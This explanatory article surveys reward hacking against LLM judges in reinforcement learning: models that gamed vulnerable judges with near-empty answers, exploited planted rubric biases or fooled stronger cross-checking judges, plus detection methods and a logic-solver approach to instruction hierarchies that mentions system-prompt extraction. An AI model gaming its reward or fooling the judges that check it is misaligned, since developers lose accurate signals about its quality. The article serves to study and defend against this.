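Some judging errors are easy to trigger. Researchers gave judges worthless answers that contained only a symbol or a phrase that might open a solution. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these answers, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. These models are old, but the same weakness severely disrupted training when a vulnerable judge provided the reward. The trained model wrote only "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its responses.

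Developers can train a judge to reject known tricks. In one experiment, this reduced the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found other strings that the improved judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

Rubric judges also have subtler biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies them with a testbed that plants known biases in a judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, models exploited six of the eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. They took longer to exploit biases that were less related to the task. An auditing agent that did not see the judge identified all six affected runs.

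In ordinary training, nobody knows the bias in advance. *Rubric Dropout* therefore uses a stronger judge from a different model family to grade the same responses every 20 steps. The gap between the two judges' scores stays constant if one is always more generous, but widens if the model learns to exploit the training judge. This method can miss the exploitation if the model learns to fool both judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a model trained against reasoning judges also fooled the stronger judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

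### A better judge with the same rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a poor response if the rubric omits something important. Suppose the tutor writes, "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68. Now add them." This reply is correct, withholds the final answer and gives the pupil a step to try, so it earns the full reward. A teacher might object that the tutor has done nearly all the work. A stronger judge would give the same score, since the rubric has no criterion for how much help is too much.

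*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this effect on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the model had not met rose from 39% to 65% during training, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. A stronger judge prevented this increase. Three frontier models then compared responses from the model trained with the stronger judge to those from the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but the original model on 78.4% when they were not.

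The stronger judge had therefore corrected many wrong verdicts without making the rubric a good description of quality. The comparison without a rubric is also an imperfect standard, because judges' overall preferences can be biased. Gupta and Joshi caution that this study is one of several that rely on a single seed or a single pairing of model and judge.

### Selecting compatible instructions with a logic solver

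*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) uses a program to determine which instructions the model should follow, rather than to grade the response. The method has four steps.

1. A parser with fixed rules splits the messages into separate instructions and labels each with its rank.
2. GPT-5-mini examines the instructions in pairs and marks those that conflict.
3. Z3, a logic solver, finds the set of instructions with the highest total weight that contains no conflicting pair.
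4. The model receives the selected instructions and a note about those it should ignore.

The weights ensure that a higher-ranked instruction always overrides a lower-ranked one that conflicts with it. Suppose system instructions have a weight of 100, user instructions 10 and tool information 1. The system message requires JSON, the user wants an advertisement in plain text, and a tool supplies product details. JSON conflicts only with plain text. The solver can keep JSON, the advertisement and the details for a total of 111, or replace JSON with plain text for a total of 21. It picks the higher total, so the user still gets an advertisement, but in JSON.

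The solver depends on GPT-5-mini to identify conflicts correctly. On 200 test pairs, half of them conflicting, GPT-5-mini was right 89.5% of the time. Checking pairs can also miss a conflict among three instructions. Any two of "recommend the train or the bus", "do not recommend the train" and "do not recommend the bus" can be followed together, but it is impossible to follow all three. Yang and colleagues leave out conflicts between equally ranked instructions, which they consider rare. The solver would have no basis for choosing between such instructions because their weights would be equal.

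With the solver, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on conflicts in a messaging tool rose from 1% to 77%, but telling the model to reason step by step, without a solver, raised it to 80%. On conflicts in a language-detection task, the solver raised the score only from 4.5% to 4.6%.

Yang and colleagues also used the solver's choices to build 43,380 training examples, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Training on these raised the language-detection score to 70.7%, but resistance to attempts to extract the system message fell from 25.6% to 20.3%. Any conflict that GPT-5-mini misjudged could also have put a wrong label in the training data.

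### Programs, hybrids and judges compared

The hybrids in the table combine a program with a model judge.

| | Programs | Hybrids | Model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Properties that fixed rules can find in the text or in tool calls | Those properties, plus others that a judge can assess | Almost anything a developer can describe |
| Usual error | Answer matching rejects good responses; incomplete tests accept bad ones | Depends on which verdicts the judge can change | Accept bad responses |
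| Cost | Low for each response, but someone must write and test each check | Intermediate | High, because a model must read every response |
| Resistance to exploitation | High if the check is exact and the model cannot alter it | Limited by the easiest part to fool | Low against tricks that the model can discover |

The usual pattern of errors has exceptions. Gupta and Joshi report that one reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The added training time also varies with the design. Huang and colleagues' hybrid for mathematics took 25.7% longer to train with than rules alone, a much larger increase than with TinyV.

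Those two hybrids send the judge only the responses that the rules reject. For the tutor, the judge needs to review the responses that the program accepts instead, because the wrong answer, the refusal and "Yes, well done!" all pass a check that bans "408".
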